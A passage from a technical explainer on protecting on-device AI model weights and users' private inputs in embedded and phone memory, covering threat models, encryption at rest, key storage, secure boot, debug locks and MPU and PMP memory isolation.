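# Protecting AI model weights and sensitive data in the memory of embedded devices

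## What has to be protected on a device, and who could read it

On-device inference means running a trained machine-learning model on the phone, camera or sensor that collects the data, instead of sending the data to a server. Developers do this because it avoids network delay, works offline and lets personal data stay on the device. The model consists of a computation graph, which fixes the order of the arithmetic, and weights, the learned numbers that the arithmetic uses. The weights, often called parameters, include biases (constants added in each layer) and, in compressed models, the scales that turn small integers back into real values.

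Running a model on a device puts its weights on hardware that the developer does not control. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that developing a proprietary language model may cost millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the weights gets the product of that spending. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that weights can also encode sensitive data. The private data that the model processes, such as a photo or a message, passes through the same memory. Protecting the weights or the private data starts with listing their readers, meaning every program, hardware block or person that could obtain the contents of the memory that holds them.

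### Memory in a small device and a large one

Flash memory keeps its contents without power and holds programs, files and models. Static RAM (SRAM) is on the same chip as the processor; it is fast, small and normally loses its contents when the power is off. Dynamic RAM (DRAM) provides gigabytes of working space but is usually on separate chips, so data travels to it over wires outside the processor. A neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural-network arithmetic, typically has its own small SRAM buffer and fetches weights piece by piece from main memory.

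A microcontroller combines a modest processor, flash and SRAM on one chip. It runs a single firmware image, often with a very small operating system or none. A phone-class processor runs many separate programs on Android, iOS or Linux, and adds external DRAM and accelerators. Huckelberry and colleagues list a typical microcontroller board with 640 KB of memory, 2 MB of storage and a 120 MHz clock, and a Samsung Galaxy S24 with 8 GB of memory, 512 GB of storage and a 3.2 GHz clock.

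Two research prototypes are near the ends of this range. The first, which Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built for *VECODI* on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q development board, is a sensor that classifies camera images. Its Arm Cortex-M33 microcontroller has 192 KB of normal RAM and 64 KB of secure RAM, which ordinary firmware cannot read. The classifier is a small version of the image-recognition network ResNet and takes about 1.2 seconds per image. It occupies 76.375 KB, about 12 KB more than the secure RAM can hold, and needs additional memory for working data while it runs.

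The other prototype is an Orange Pi board on which Wang and colleagues ran the language model Llama-3-8B. Its processor, a Rockchip 3588, has a built-in NPU that processes a prompt 12.5 times as fast as the board's ordinary processor cores. The model has about eight billion weights at 8 bits each, or about 8 GB, roughly a hundred thousand times the size of the sensor's classifier. Working data brings the total to 8.4 GB, a large share of any phone's memory, since commodity phones have at most 24 GB. Anyone can download Llama-3-8B, so here it stands in for a proprietary model of the same size.

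### The circuits that check memory accesses

A processor runs each piece of code at a privilege level. Applications run at the lowest level and the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at a higher one. Larger Arm chips add a level for a hypervisor, which runs whole operating systems as guests, and a top level for a small monitor program. Only privileged code can configure the circuits that check memory accesses, so an application cannot change the access rules they enforce. An attacker who controls the kernel can change most of those rules.

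Many microcontrollers have a memory protection unit (MPU), which checks each memory access by the processor against the permissions for a short list of address regions and blocks any access that isn't allowed. Phone-class processors have a memory management unit (MMU), which translates a program's addresses into physical addresses, one page (usually 4 KB) at a time. Each process has its own translation table and cannot access memory pages missing from it. Kiri and colleagues point out that microcontrollers lack an MMU, so an operating system or hypervisor cannot separate programs on them in the usual ways.

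The MPU and the MMU check only the processor's memory accesses. In direct memory access (DMA), a camera interface, network chip or accelerator reads and writes memory without going through the processor. Larger chips can place another circuit, the IOMMU, between these components and memory to translate and check their accesses. Arm calls its version the SMMU. The IOMMU still has to let the NPU read the weights, because the NPU needs them to run the model.

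A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the main operating system cannot read. Arm's TrustZone is the common example on phones and newer microcontrollers. It divides the chip into a normal world, which runs Android or the ordinary firmware, and a secure world. Normal-world software cannot read secure-world memory at any privilege level, even if an attacker has taken over the kernel. This protection depends on the hardware and all the software inside the secure world, together called the trusted computing base (TCB), and a flaw in any of it can expose everything. Many of the smallest devices have no TEE, which is why Huckelberry and colleagues left TEE attacks out of their microcontroller survey.

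### The copies of a set of weights

Developers distribute models as files. On Android, the file comes inside the app's installation package or as a separate download that keeps the package small, as *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports three routes for Apple's own system models. Some are part of the signed system volume and change only with an operating-system update, some come as variants for A/B tests, and others download on demand. The files are often identical across devices. All 22 iPadOS model files in one format, for example, matched their iPhone counterparts exactly. A person who copies such a file from one device, or from a public firmware image, doesn't need to extract it from another device.

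The device stores the file in flash. Linux manages the Orange Pi's file system, so any program that controls Linux could read a plaintext model there. Wang and colleagues therefore store the model in encrypted form. On the sensor, the weights and firmware are in the same flash image.

Ordinary hardware cannot compute on encrypted numbers, so it has to decrypt them into RAM first. A design that keeps the sensor's whole classifier secret therefore holds two copies, ciphertext in flash and plaintext in RAM. On the board, the plaintext tends to stay in memory for longer than one request, because restoring everything from a cold start can delay the first word of an answer by 11.6 seconds. The system avoids part of that delay by keeping some decrypted weights in secure memory while the model is idle.

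This buffer is the weak point of file encryption on a phone without a TEE. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an Android component that classifies content on the phone, discusses two precautions: storing the model only in encrypted form, and downloading it straight into memory for each use. Both keep a plaintext file out of storage, but someone with privileged access to the running phone can still capture the model as the inference software loads it. The researchers did not need to do this for SafetyCore's own model, which they recovered from its stored file.

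An accelerator may require another copy of the weights. A compiler rearranges the weights and operations for one particular NPU, and some systems save the result so that the next launch is quicker. The unfamiliar format gives little protection, even on Apple devices, which run compiled bundles for which no public decompiler exists. Agyemang and colleagues found four kinds of weight container, all of them raw numbers with at most a small index in front, and turned 155 compiled bundles back into packages that standard desktop tools can load and run. Compression to 8 or 16 bits does not hide the values either. If a developer encrypts the shipped file but lets the compiler save its output unencrypted, the device still stores a readable copy of the weights.

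After use, the numbers stay in memory until something overwrites them. Kiri and colleagues note that if their sensor reset while working, decrypted weights might survive in normal RAM, where the restarted firmware could read them. They propose clearing that memory at every start. On the board, the secure world's operating system wipes memory before returning it to Linux. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask that protection cover the shipped file and every later form in which a device stores, loads or transforms the model.

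### The path of a private input

The device acquires input data only after it ships. On the sensor, a camera sends an image over a serial link, and driver code writes it into a buffer. Preprocessing code scales the image to the size the classifier requires, creating another version. Each layer of the network then produces activations, the intermediate values between input and output, and the last layer produces a class label. Traces of the image can remain in the buffers and on the stack, which holds temporary data, after the sensor sends the label.

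On the board, the input is text. Wang and colleagues note that mobile applications can add a user's data to a prompt automatically, so the prompt may hold more than the user typed. The language model converts the text into numbers and computes activations. It also fills a KV cache, which holds intermediate values for text it has already processed. This cache starts at the size of the prompt and grows with every piece of text the model generates. In Wang and colleagues' design, it disappears when the answer is complete. Until then, the cache amounts to a transformed record of the conversation, and a scheme that protects only the prompt would leave it exposed.

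Every buyer of a product may receive the same weights, so an attacker can steal them by buying a device and working on it for months. An input exists on one person's device for a short time, so an attacker who wants to read it must reach that device, usually while the model runs or soon afterward.

### Who could read each copy

Another app is the weakest potential reader. On a phone, the MMU and file permissions keep it out of other programs' memory and private files. The rules for shared system files are looser. Agyemang and colleagues note that an ordinary sandboxed app on an Apple device can request that the system load models from any system path visible from the sandbox. On a microcontroller, the equivalent is another piece of the same firmware, such as a network library, which can read every address the firmware can unless MPU rules restrict it.

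An attacker who compromises the operating system can read far more. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models on phones, notes that mobile kernels are large and prone to bugs, and that an attacker who controls the kernel can take both the weights and the user's data during inference. On Apple devices, an attacker with root (full administrative) rights can read every model file. Apple's sealed system volume does not prevent this, because the seal only protects the files against modification.

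A DMA device can access memory that the MMU would block an application from accessing. Wang and colleagues include malicious transfers by peripherals among the attacks their board must withstand. Kiri and colleagues assume that the DMA controller follows the same division between secure and normal memory as the processor; otherwise, a DMA transfer could bypass the sensor's isolation.

The debug port is a connector or set of pins the manufacturer uses to load and test firmware. If it stays open after production, anyone with a cable can read the memory directly. Huckelberry and colleagues rate this kind of memory extraction at 4.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale of severity. The score is lower because the attacker must hold the device, but the attack requires no password and little skill. Many chips have a low-cost defense called readout protection, a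 setting that blocks the port from accessing internal flash.

Someone with physical access can also read a separate flash chip or tap the wires between the processor and DRAM. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their claims because TrustZone does not encrypt DRAM. Kiri and colleagues defend against an attacker who has copied the flash contents, but they exclude fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it skips a check) and side channels (leaks through power use, timing and similar effects).

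The device's owner can act as any of these readers, with the hardware in hand, unlimited time and, on many phones, a way to gain root access. Developers guard weights against the owner, and Wang and colleagues name a "curious user" as a possible thief, ahead of the malicious app. Inputs need protection for the owner's sake, from other apps, a hacked system, a thief and sometimes the developer. A screen lock or permission dialog helps to protect a photo because the owner wants it to work, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to copy the weights. The data may also be about someone other than the owner. A doorbell camera, for example, records visitors, whose interests the owner may not share.

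The table lists who could read each copy on an ordinary device if the developer added no special protection. The owner is listed only for weights, because owners usually already know their own inputs.

| Asset | State | Possible readers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shipped file in an app package or firmware update | Anyone who can download the package; the owner |
| Weights | File or image in the device's flash | Compromised operating system; debug port; person with physical access; the owner |
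| Weights | Plaintext buffer in RAM during inference | Compromised operating system; DMA device; debug port; person who taps external DRAM; the owner, with root rights; other firmware code on a microcontroller without MPU rules |
| Weights | Version compiled for the NPU | The same readers as for flash if the system saves it, and as for RAM while it runs |
| Weights | Leftovers in RAM after use or a reset | Compromised operating system; the next program to receive the memory, if nothing wipes it first; the owner, with root rights |
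| Private input | Sensor buffer or prompt | The app that collects it; compromised operating system; DMA device |
| Private input | Activations and KV cache | Compromised operating system; DMA device, including the NPU; debug port |
| Private input | Output and leftovers | The app that receives the output; compromised operating system; the next program to receive the memory, if nothing wipes it first |

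Researchers have paid more attention to the upper half of this table. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works and found that half of the proposed defenses address model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Wang and colleagues protect activations and the KV cache, but the reason they give is that these values may help an attacker steal the model.

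### Which attackers are realistic

Huang and colleagues sort attackers into three classes by where they intervene. An input-level attacker controls only the model's inputs. A model-level attacker copies or alters the model file on a device. An execution-level attacker observes or interferes with the running system, for instance by reading a decrypted buffer in memory.

They judge input-level attacks the least practical on phones, since the user normally controls the camera input and the prompt. Model-level attacks are often more practical, because every installation puts the model file where an attacker can study it. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own phone with monitoring tools installed, but they require much stronger assumptions against another person's phone in live use or against a TEE. By this ranking and the table above, the greatest threat to weights is the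 device's owner or a competitor who buys one unit. Stealing inputs is harder, though a remote kernel exploit would remove much of the difficulty.

Several groups have measured how often developers leave models unprotected. Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not protect their models. The researchers counted only encryption as protection, and recognized it by the near-random distribution of bytes in a file. The models they then extracted from protected apps were mostly commercial products for tasks such as face recognition, reading bank cards and detecting malware.

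Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *SoK*, applied the same detection tool to about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onward. They could extract 48.81% of roughly 16,500 models in plaintext. After they removed duplicates, 33.83% of the remaining 3,000 or so models were unprotected. The share fell because unprotected models recur in more apps than protected ones do. Some of these repeated models may be public ones that nobody needs to hide, so the lower figure is the better guide to how developers treat their own models.

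A newer count of third-party apps found much less protection. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with TensorFlow Lite models. These apps contained 1,345 plaintext models and 21 encrypted ones, so more than 98% were unencrypted. This does not show that protection has declined since 2020, because the crawl covered only one format and searched for typical model file names, which can miss encrypted models under disguised names.

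The most recent measurement, from November 2026, concerns Apple's own system models. Agyemang and colleagues examined 1,137 model artifacts from several Apple platforms and found weights exposed in plaintext in 368 of them, about a third. The rest are not necessarily protected. The researchers recognized no encryption in any container, and they used format-specific parsers to read many of the files that their automatic scan could not classify. The count of exposed artifacts covers 281 weight files totaling 370 MiB, but 43 of those files qualified only on samples in which every value was the same. A stricter test that excludes them leaves 238 files and 177 MiB. Even so, Apple ships many of its models without hiding the weights, although it has full control of its hardware and operating system.

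When a model file is encrypted, attackers can still look in memory for the plaintext that the app must create for its own use, and their results vary with their tools and patience. Sun and colleagues reported that simple techniques recovered models from 66% of the apps that did use protection. Some years later, Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models and recovered none of them completely. Some apps blocked the monitoring software, and others required a local bank account or a foreign phone number before they would run the model. In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues recovered 90.48% of their 21 encrypted models with an improved method, compared with 33.33% using the older one. The samples are small, but none of these attackers needed to break a cipher, because they all looked for the plaintext instead.

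## Protecting stored weights: encryption, keys and debug locks

Encryption at rest means storing data in encrypted form and decrypting it only for use. It protects weights from people who obtain the storage but do not control the running device, such as someone who downloads an app package, removes a flash chip or copies a memory card. Encryption also makes a model harder to find. *Breaking SafetyCore* explains that common model formats have recognizable markers, which a file search can detect unless they are encrypted.

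In a compressed model, software recovers each weight from a small integer q with a scale s and an offset z: w ≈ s × (q − z). Encrypting only s and z would hide little, so the integers need encryption too. Without it, an attacker who read the integers could still see how the weights in a layer compare with one another.

### Decrypting a file or decrypting each read

If a model file is encrypted, software decrypts the weights into RAM before the inference engine uses them. Most designs use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The plaintext weights stay in RAM while the model is loaded, and the key is often there too during decryption.

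STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to security for STM32 MCUs* (2026), which covers the sensor prototype's microcontroller family, lists two drawbacks of decrypting into SRAM, the delay and the space the plaintext takes up. The delay grows with the size of the model and becomes a serious problem for an 8 GB language model on a phone. In *IP Protection in TinyML*, Wang, Wu and colleagues reduced the amount of SRAM needed on a similar STM32 board with 256 KB of SRAM. Their system keeps as many layers as possible in internal flash and stores the rest, encrypted, on an SD card. It loads and decrypts one layer at a time in secure-world SRAM, and it can fetch the next layer from the card while computing the current one.

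Transparent flash encryption moves decryption into a circuit between the flash and the processor. A program reads an address as usual, and the circuit fetches the ciphertext stored there and returns plaintext. The ESP32, a low-cost wireless microcontroller from Espressif, works this way. According to Espressif's *Flash Encryption*, the hardware decrypts any flash region that software has mapped into the processor's address space. The decrypted data goes into the chip's internal RAM and cache.

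The equivalent circuit on several STM32 chips, called OTFDEC, uses AES in counter mode. The cipher encrypts a number derived from the address to produce a mask, and the circuit combines the mask with the stored data by exclusive-or, which flips each data bit where the mask has a 1. Leaving out a fixed starting value, P = C ⊕ E_K(a), where P is the plaintext at address a, C is the ciphertext and E_K is the cipher with key K. The mask doesn't depend on neighboring data, so the chip can decrypt any small piece of the model separately. Decryption adds at most 12 bus cycles to a read and uses no SRAM. The circuit handles up to four regions of flash, each with its own key.

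Transparent encryption leaves no complete plaintext copy in RAM, but any code that can read the mapped address gets plaintext. A malicious library in the firmware, or a debugger if the port is open, could copy the whole model without the key. Transparent encryption therefore protects weights from someone who reads the flash chip directly, but not from the device's own software. An encrypted file can also protect them from ordinary firmware if only the secure world holds the key, because that firmware can then read only ciphertext from flash and cannot read the RAM that holds the plaintext.

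The N6, a newer STM32 chip, decrypts data closer to the units that process it. Its NPU has "stream engines" that carry data between memory and the processing units, and STMicroelectronics built encryption and decryption into them. Weights can therefore stay encrypted in external memory with little slowdown. STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU* describes a compiler option that generates the setup code. The feature covers the weights, but encrypting activations, isolating the NPU's software and delivering the keys remain separate tasks for the product's developer.

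### Detecting changes to the ciphertext

Encryption hides data but does not necessarily reveal that someone has altered it. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. For example, an 8-bit weight of 5 is 00000101 in binary. An attacker who knows where the weight is stored can flip the top bit of its ciphertext in flash without the key. The weight then decrypts to 10000101, which the processor reads as −123.

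The ESP32 uses a different encryption mode in which changing one bit scrambles a whole block of data, so precise edits are harder. The chip still accepts the scrambled block. The security company Fox-IT notes that the scheme provides confidentiality without guaranteeing integrity. An attacker could also save an old encrypted block and later write it back to the same address, where it would decrypt correctly.

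Such changes can make a classifier fail. If the same flash holds the firmware, they also threaten secrecy, because altered firmware might send out the weights it can read. STMicroelectronics recommends combining encryption with integrity protection. It treats a signature as the minimum for anything in external flash and encryption as necessary only for confidential content.

A plain hash, a short fingerprint of the data, reveals accidental damage but not tampering by an attacker who can replace both the file and its hash. Two common solutions add a key. In authenticated encryption, such as the AES-GCM mode, the device uses one secret key both to decrypt the file and to check a tag attached to it. In a digital signature, the developer signs the file with a private key that never leaves the company, and the device checks the signature with a public key. The signature is safer for a file that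 goes to many devices. Someone who extracts a shared AES-GCM key from one device can forge models that all the others accept, but they can't forge signatures with a public key.

Software should verify the same copy of the weights that it will use. If a device verifies external flash at startup and then keeps reading weights from it, someone with access to the flash could change them after the check. Copying the weights into internal memory before verifying them avoids this, but it uses the SRAM that transparent decryption was meant to save.

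### Keys fused into the chip

Storing an encryption key in the same app package as the model gives little protection, since anyone who downloads the app gets both. Many chips therefore contain a root secret that software cannot read. The ESP32 stores its flash encryption key in eFuses, on-chip switches that the manufacturer can set only once, and by default the hardware blocks software from reading the key. The newer ESP32-S3 has six 256-bit key blocks. According to Espressif's *Flash Encryption*, it uses one block for the 128-bit version of its cipher or two for the 256-bit version.

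Data in one-time programmable memory can't be changed, but it may still be readable. STMicroelectronics notes that the ordinary one-time programmable area on STM32 chips has no automatic restriction on reading. To protect secrets, some of these chips have a hardened AES circuit that can use a key derived from the chip's hardware unique key. The derived key never appears in memory that software can address.

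Engineers rarely encrypt a model directly with the root secret. They pass the secret through a key derivation function together with a label, for example:

K_model = KDF(K_root, "model weights", model name)

The function is one-way, so someone who steals K_model cannot calculate K_root or the keys the device derived with other labels. A device can use one derived key for weights and another for a user's photos.

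A company can also derive each device's key from a master key and the device's serial number. Each STM32 has a unique 96-bit identifier suitable for this, but the identifier is not secret, so the derived keys are only as safe as the master key. The master key should stay on the company's server. If every device held it, an attacker who extracted it from one device could calculate the keys of all of them.

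Even when every device has its own key, a developer can distribute a single encrypted model file by using key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another. The developer encrypts the model once with a random content key, then wraps that content key separately for each device. Each device downloads the shared file and its own wrapped key, recovers the content key inside protected hardware or software, and decrypts the model.

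### What one stolen key opens

Suppose a company has sold 100,000 cameras that run the same model and share one encryption key. A thief who extracts the key from one camera can decrypt the model file from any of them, and every future version that the company encrypts with that key. If the cameras also use the key to encrypt recordings, the thief can read the recordings on any camera whose storage he obtains.

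Suppose the company wraps a content key for each camera. Standard key wrapping turns a 16-byte AES key into 24 bytes, so 100,000 wrapped keys take up 2.4 MB. Encrypting the model separately for each camera would take up about 7.6 GB for the sensor's small classifier and 800 TB for an 8 GB language model.

| What a key stolen from one camera opens | One fleet-wide key | Content key wrapped for each camera |
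|---|---|---|
| Current model | Yes | Yes, because the thief can unwrap the content key |
| Next version of the model | Yes, unless the company replaces the key on all 100,000 cameras | Only if the company wraps the new content key for the stolen camera |
| Recordings on the other 99,999 cameras | Yes, if the fleet-wide key protects them | No, if each camera encrypts recordings with its own key |

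Per-device keys do not protect the current model, because a thief can still get it by breaking into any one camera, even if each camera's file is encrypted separately. They do limit a leak of private data to the compromised camera. They also let the company exclude that camera from the next release, if it can identify it. A leaked content key does not help with this, because all the cameras received the same one.

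Physical attacks are hard to carry out across many devices, but a decryption key or decrypted model taken from one device can support a software attack on millions, according to *Using PSA Security Toolbox to protect ML on the edge* (Vakulenko, 2020), a guide from the chip designer Arm.

Keys can also be stolen at the factory. Devices often receive their firmware, model and keys at a contract manufacturer, and Vakulenko warns that unauthorized staff there might copy the model key. A company can install physically secured equipment on the production line, or it can buy chips that already contain initial keys and use those to deliver the model key in encrypted form, at the factory or after the customer has connected the device. For some STM32 chips, STMicroelectronics has a similar service that lets a company encrypt its firmware before sending it to the factory, where a hardware security module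 controls the installation.

### Releasing the key only to approved firmware

Even if software cannot read the root secret, malicious firmware could still use it by having the chip decrypt the model. The device must therefore check which firmware is running before it makes the key available.

Secure boot verifies the firmware at startup. The processor first runs a small program that nobody can modify. On an STM32, this program checks the chip's security settings, configures protections such as the MPU, and verifies the main firmware's signature before starting it. If the developer has compiled the model into the firmware, as is common on microcontrollers, one signature covers both. A model that is updated separately or comes from a different supplier needs its own verification key.

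Secure boot and encryption depend on each other. Espressif advises using both for a secure environment and requires extra configuration when a developer uses flash encryption without secure boot.

Several STM32 series restrict access to keys as the device starts up. Startup code can use secrets in a "secure hide" area of flash just after a reset, but the area then closes until the next reset, so the main program cannot reach them. The STM32H5 does this in stages, with the hardware closing access to the keys of earlier levels as startup moves to each new level. Attackers who later take over the main program can reach only what that program could already use, which may include the decrypted weights.

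A valid signature shows who made the firmware, but that firmware may no longer be safe. For example, if version 7 of a camera's firmware has a bug that exposes memory and version 8 fixes it, an attacker with a copy of version 7 could reinstall it, pass the signature check and use the bug to read the model. Rollback protection prevents this by comparing the firmware's version with a counter that can only increase. Once the counter reaches 8, the camera rejects version 7.

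The counter needs protected storage that survives a power cut, since otherwise an attacker could restore an old value together with the old firmware. On STM32 chips with TrustZone, Arm's Trusted Firmware-M supports a non-volatile counter, while STMicroelectronics' simpler secure-boot package does not. A server can also withhold a content key until the device has attested to its firmware.

### Debug locks on real chips

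Readout protection blocks the other easy route to the weights, the debug port. STM32 chips offer the levels in the table below. Levels 1 and 2 also block access to flash through the startup loader in the chip's own memory.

| STM32 level | What a debugger can read | How to lower the protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of flash | No protection to lower |
| 0.5, only with TrustZone | The normal world's flash, but not secure areas | Returning to level 0 erases all flash |
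| 1 | No flash; a read attempt causes an error | Returning to level 0 erases all flash; returning to 0.5 erases the normal world's part |
| 2 | Nothing, because the debug port is off | Impossible on most series; some accept a secret key set in advance |

STMicroelectronics recommends at least level 1 for every consumer product and requires level 2 for applications that need stronger security, such as those whose code must never change. At level 2, engineers may be unable to examine a faulty device that a customer returns. The STM32H5 series replaces these levels with a longer list of "product states". One of them, Closed, is like level 2 but lets someone with valid authorization reopen the chip.

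Level 1 can be too weak for an encrypted model. On the STM32L4, for example, the list of memories it protects includes flash and one block of SRAM but not the main SRAM, so a debugger could still read weights decrypted there. STMicroelectronics similarly says that encrypted code from external flash loses its confidentiality if level 2 does not protect the decrypted copy.

Nordic Semiconductor's nRF52 microcontrollers, common in Bluetooth products, have a simpler lock called access-port protection. When it is on, a debugger cannot read the processor's registers or any memory. The debugger can still use a small control port to issue a command that erases the flash and RAM and then unlocks the chip. As on an STM32 at level 1, the lock is meant to let someone reuse the chip without recovering what was on it.

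This kind of lock protects only flash inside the chip. The ESP32's flash is usually a separate component that anyone with physical access can read, so Espressif relies on encryption instead. Turning on flash encryption also disables the chip's debug port by default. A developer who keeps the port open for testing has to close it before the product ships.

### Why execute-only flash cannot hold weights

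Some STM32 chips can mark part of their flash as execute-only, as STMicroelectronics' *Proprietary code read-out protection on STM32L4, STM32L4+, STM32G4 and STM32WB Series MCUs* (2021) explains. The processor fetches instructions and reads data over separate paths, and execute-only flash accepts instruction fetches but rejects data reads, whether they come from a debugger or from the device's own firmware. A company can therefore sell a chip containing a secret algorithm that its customer's program can run but not copy.

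Execute-only flash can't protect weights stored as data, because the processor has to load them over the data path and execute-only flash blocks data reads. The constants of a protected algorithm have to go in a separate, readable region for the same reason. A programmer could write each weight into an instruction, but the instruction would take at least twice the space of an 8-bit weight, and the program could no longer run through a table of weights in a compact loop. Execute-only flash can still protect a proprietary preprocessing routine. On newer STM32 chips with TrustZone, the secure world replaces execute-only flash and can protect data as well.

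### Defeats by fault injection

A debug lock is a check that circuits or startup code perform, and a brief disturbance of the supply voltage can make it fail. STMicroelectronics estimates that the equipment for such attacks, which leave the chip intact, costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. Attacks that open the chip cost more than $100,000. Faults have exposed stored secrets on chips from all three manufacturers, so Huckelberry and colleagues understate the danger when they score fault injection as a threat to a device's integrity and availability but not its confidentiality.

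In November 2019, a researcher who publishes as LimitedResults extracted the flash encryption and secure boot keys from the eFuses of an ESP32. In June 2020, the same researcher reopened the debug port of a locked Nordic nRF52840 and gained access to its flash. Both manufacturers changed later revisions of their chips, but could not repair those already in products. Espressif responded with the hardened ESP32 V3, and Nordic changed the lock so that the port stays closed after every reset unless both a stored setting and the running firmware open it.

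The STM32 case, from January 2020, involved Trezor hardware wallets, which store the keys to cryptocurrency. With about 15 minutes of physical access, Kraken Security Labs bypassed the readout protection of the wallets' STM32F2 and STM32F4 chips and extracted the encrypted secret. Trezor could not fix the chips with an update, so it advised owners to add a passphrase that the wallet does not store. A device that has to run a model unattended cannot use this defense, because it must hold everything it needs to decrypt the weights.

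Many newer STM32 series have a "unique boot entry", which forces the processor to start from one approved location, but the F2 and F4 series lack it. STMicroelectronics describes the feature as extra assurance against such disturbances, even at level 2. The company also says that general-purpose microcontrollers are not the best choice against the most advanced physical attacks, and suggests adding a secure element, a separate chip built and certified to resist them. A secure element can guard the model key well, but the main chip still needs the weights in plaintext.

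### Encrypted models recovered from phones

For *THEMIS* in 2025, Huang and colleagues took encrypted models from the memory of phone apps, then loaded each one and ran it on random inputs to confirm that it was a complete, working copy. Custom encryption and unusual inference software slow this kind of attack, which is why Huang and colleagues consider reliable extraction far from trivial in their 2026 survey of AI on phones.

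Apple's encryption for third-party apps held up better in one published test. When a developer chooses to encrypt a model, Apple's tools encrypt it with AES and send the key to Apple's servers. The app downloads the key when it first starts, so the key isn't in the app package. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles both the download and the decryption.

Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, studied Apple's model encryption and could not obtain the key because Apple had heavily obscured the code that requests and stores it. Pastuszak then attached a debugger to the running app and called the model's prediction functions directly with chosen inputs. This allowed unauthorized use of the model even though its weights stayed encrypted in storage.

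## Isolating weights in a microcontroller's memory

Encryption and debug locks keep outsiders from reading the weights, but an attacker who takes over one part of the firmware, such as a network library, can still copy the model with ordinary load instructions. A microcontroller without an MMU needs another circuit to block those reads.

The examples below use a chip whose flash begins at address 0. The sensor's classifier takes up 78,208 bytes (76.375 KB) of this flash, from byte 262,144 to byte 340,351. The inference code has to read these bytes, but the network library should not. An attacker who controls the library tries to read byte 300,000. The arithmetic would be the same for a copy in RAM.

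### One read through the Arm MPU

Armv7-M is the architecture of Arm's Cortex-M3, M4 and M7 processors. Its MPU typically has eight regions. For each one, privileged code sets an address range and separate permissions for privileged and unprivileged code. The network library must run unprivileged, because the MPU can't otherwise distinguish it from the operating system. Its attempted read then goes as follows:

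1. The library executes a load instruction for byte 300,000. The MPU receives the address, the type of access and the current privilege level.
2. The MPU compares the address with its active regions and finds that it lies in the one covering the weights. If several regions overlap, the one with the highest number applies.
3. That region allows privileged reads but gives unprivileged code no access, so the MPU blocks the load and the library receives no data.
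4. The processor raises a fault and jumps to a privileged handler, which can stop the library or restart the device.

An unprivileged read that matches no region also fails. The operating system allows unprivileged reads of the region holding the model before the inference code runs, and blocks them again afterward. If it fails to block them again even once, the network library can read the whole model.

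The size of an Armv7-M region must be a power of two, and the region must start at a multiple of its size. The classifier does not fit in a 64 KB region, so the developer needs a 128 KB one. The MPU divides this into eight subregions of 16 KB (16,384 bytes), which the developer can switch off individually. The 78,208-byte model would fill about 4.77 subregions, so it needs five, which cover 81,920 bytes. Byte 300,000 is 37,856 bytes into the region, so it is in the third subregion.

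The five subregions extend 3,712 bytes past the end of the model, and anything stored there gets the same permissions as the weights. The network library could not access a network buffer placed in that space. Developers usually leave such gaps empty or fill them with other data that only the inference code uses. Enabling all eight subregions would increase the gap to 52,864 bytes, which is more than a quarter of the sensor's 192 KB of normal RAM, if the model were stored in that RAM. A developer could instead cover the model with a 64 KB region followed by seven 2 KB subregions of a 16 KB region. This would reduce the gap to 1,664 bytes but use two of the eight regions.

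The newer Armv8-M architecture, which the sensor's Cortex-M33 uses, defines a region by its first and last addresses in steps of 32 bytes. The classifier is exactly 2,444 steps long, so one region fits it without a gap. Armv8-M regions may not overlap, and an access to an address in two regions causes a fault. A developer who wants to open the rest of flash to the network library therefore needs one region for the flash before the model and another for the flash after it, instead of opening all of flash and then closing the part with the weights.

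### The same read on a RISC-V chip

RISC-V is an open processor architecture, and its equivalent of the MPU is physical memory protection (PMP). The specification allows up to 64 PMP entries, though small chips often have 16 or fewer. The processor checks the entries in order, and the first one that matches the address determines whether the access may proceed. Ordinary code runs in user mode, and the most privileged code runs in machine mode.

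One PMP entry can describe a range whose size is a power of two. The entry stores the start address divided by four and encodes the size as a run of 1s at the end of that number, where *k* ones mean 2^(*k*+3) bytes. Fourteen ones give 2^17, or 131,072 bytes, which is the smallest single range that holds the classifier. PMP has no subregions to switch off, so the range includes 52,864 bytes outside the classifier.

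Two entries can instead mark the lower and upper boundaries of the range. For the classifier, they hold 262,144 ÷ 4 = 65,536 and 340,352 ÷ 4 = 85,088. The attempted read at address 300,000 falls between them, since 300,000 ÷ 4 = 75,000. If the permissions for this range don't include reading, the processor raises an access fault and the library receives no data. A user-mode read that matches no entry also fails.

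The table compares the ways to cover the 78,208 bytes.

| Circuit and setting | Entries used | Bytes covered | Gap in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armv7-M MPU, full 128 KB region | 1 | 131,072 | 52,864 |
| Armv7-M MPU, five of eight subregions | 1 | 81,920 | 3,712 |
| Armv7-M MPU, 64 KB region plus seven 2 KB subregions | 2 | 79,872 | 1,664 |
| Armv8-M MPU | 1 | 78,208 | 0 |
| PMP, one power-of-two range | 1 | 131,072 | 52,864 |
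| PMP, two boundaries | 2 | 78,208 | 0 |
| PMP, ranges of 64 KB, 8 KB, 4 KB, 256 bytes and 128 bytes | 5 | 78,208 | 0 |

### TrustZone-M and its attribution units

TrustZone-M is the version of TrustZone for microcontrollers. Code stored in secure memory runs in the secure world, and all other code runs in the normal world. Normal-world code therefore can't enter the secure world by raising its privilege level.

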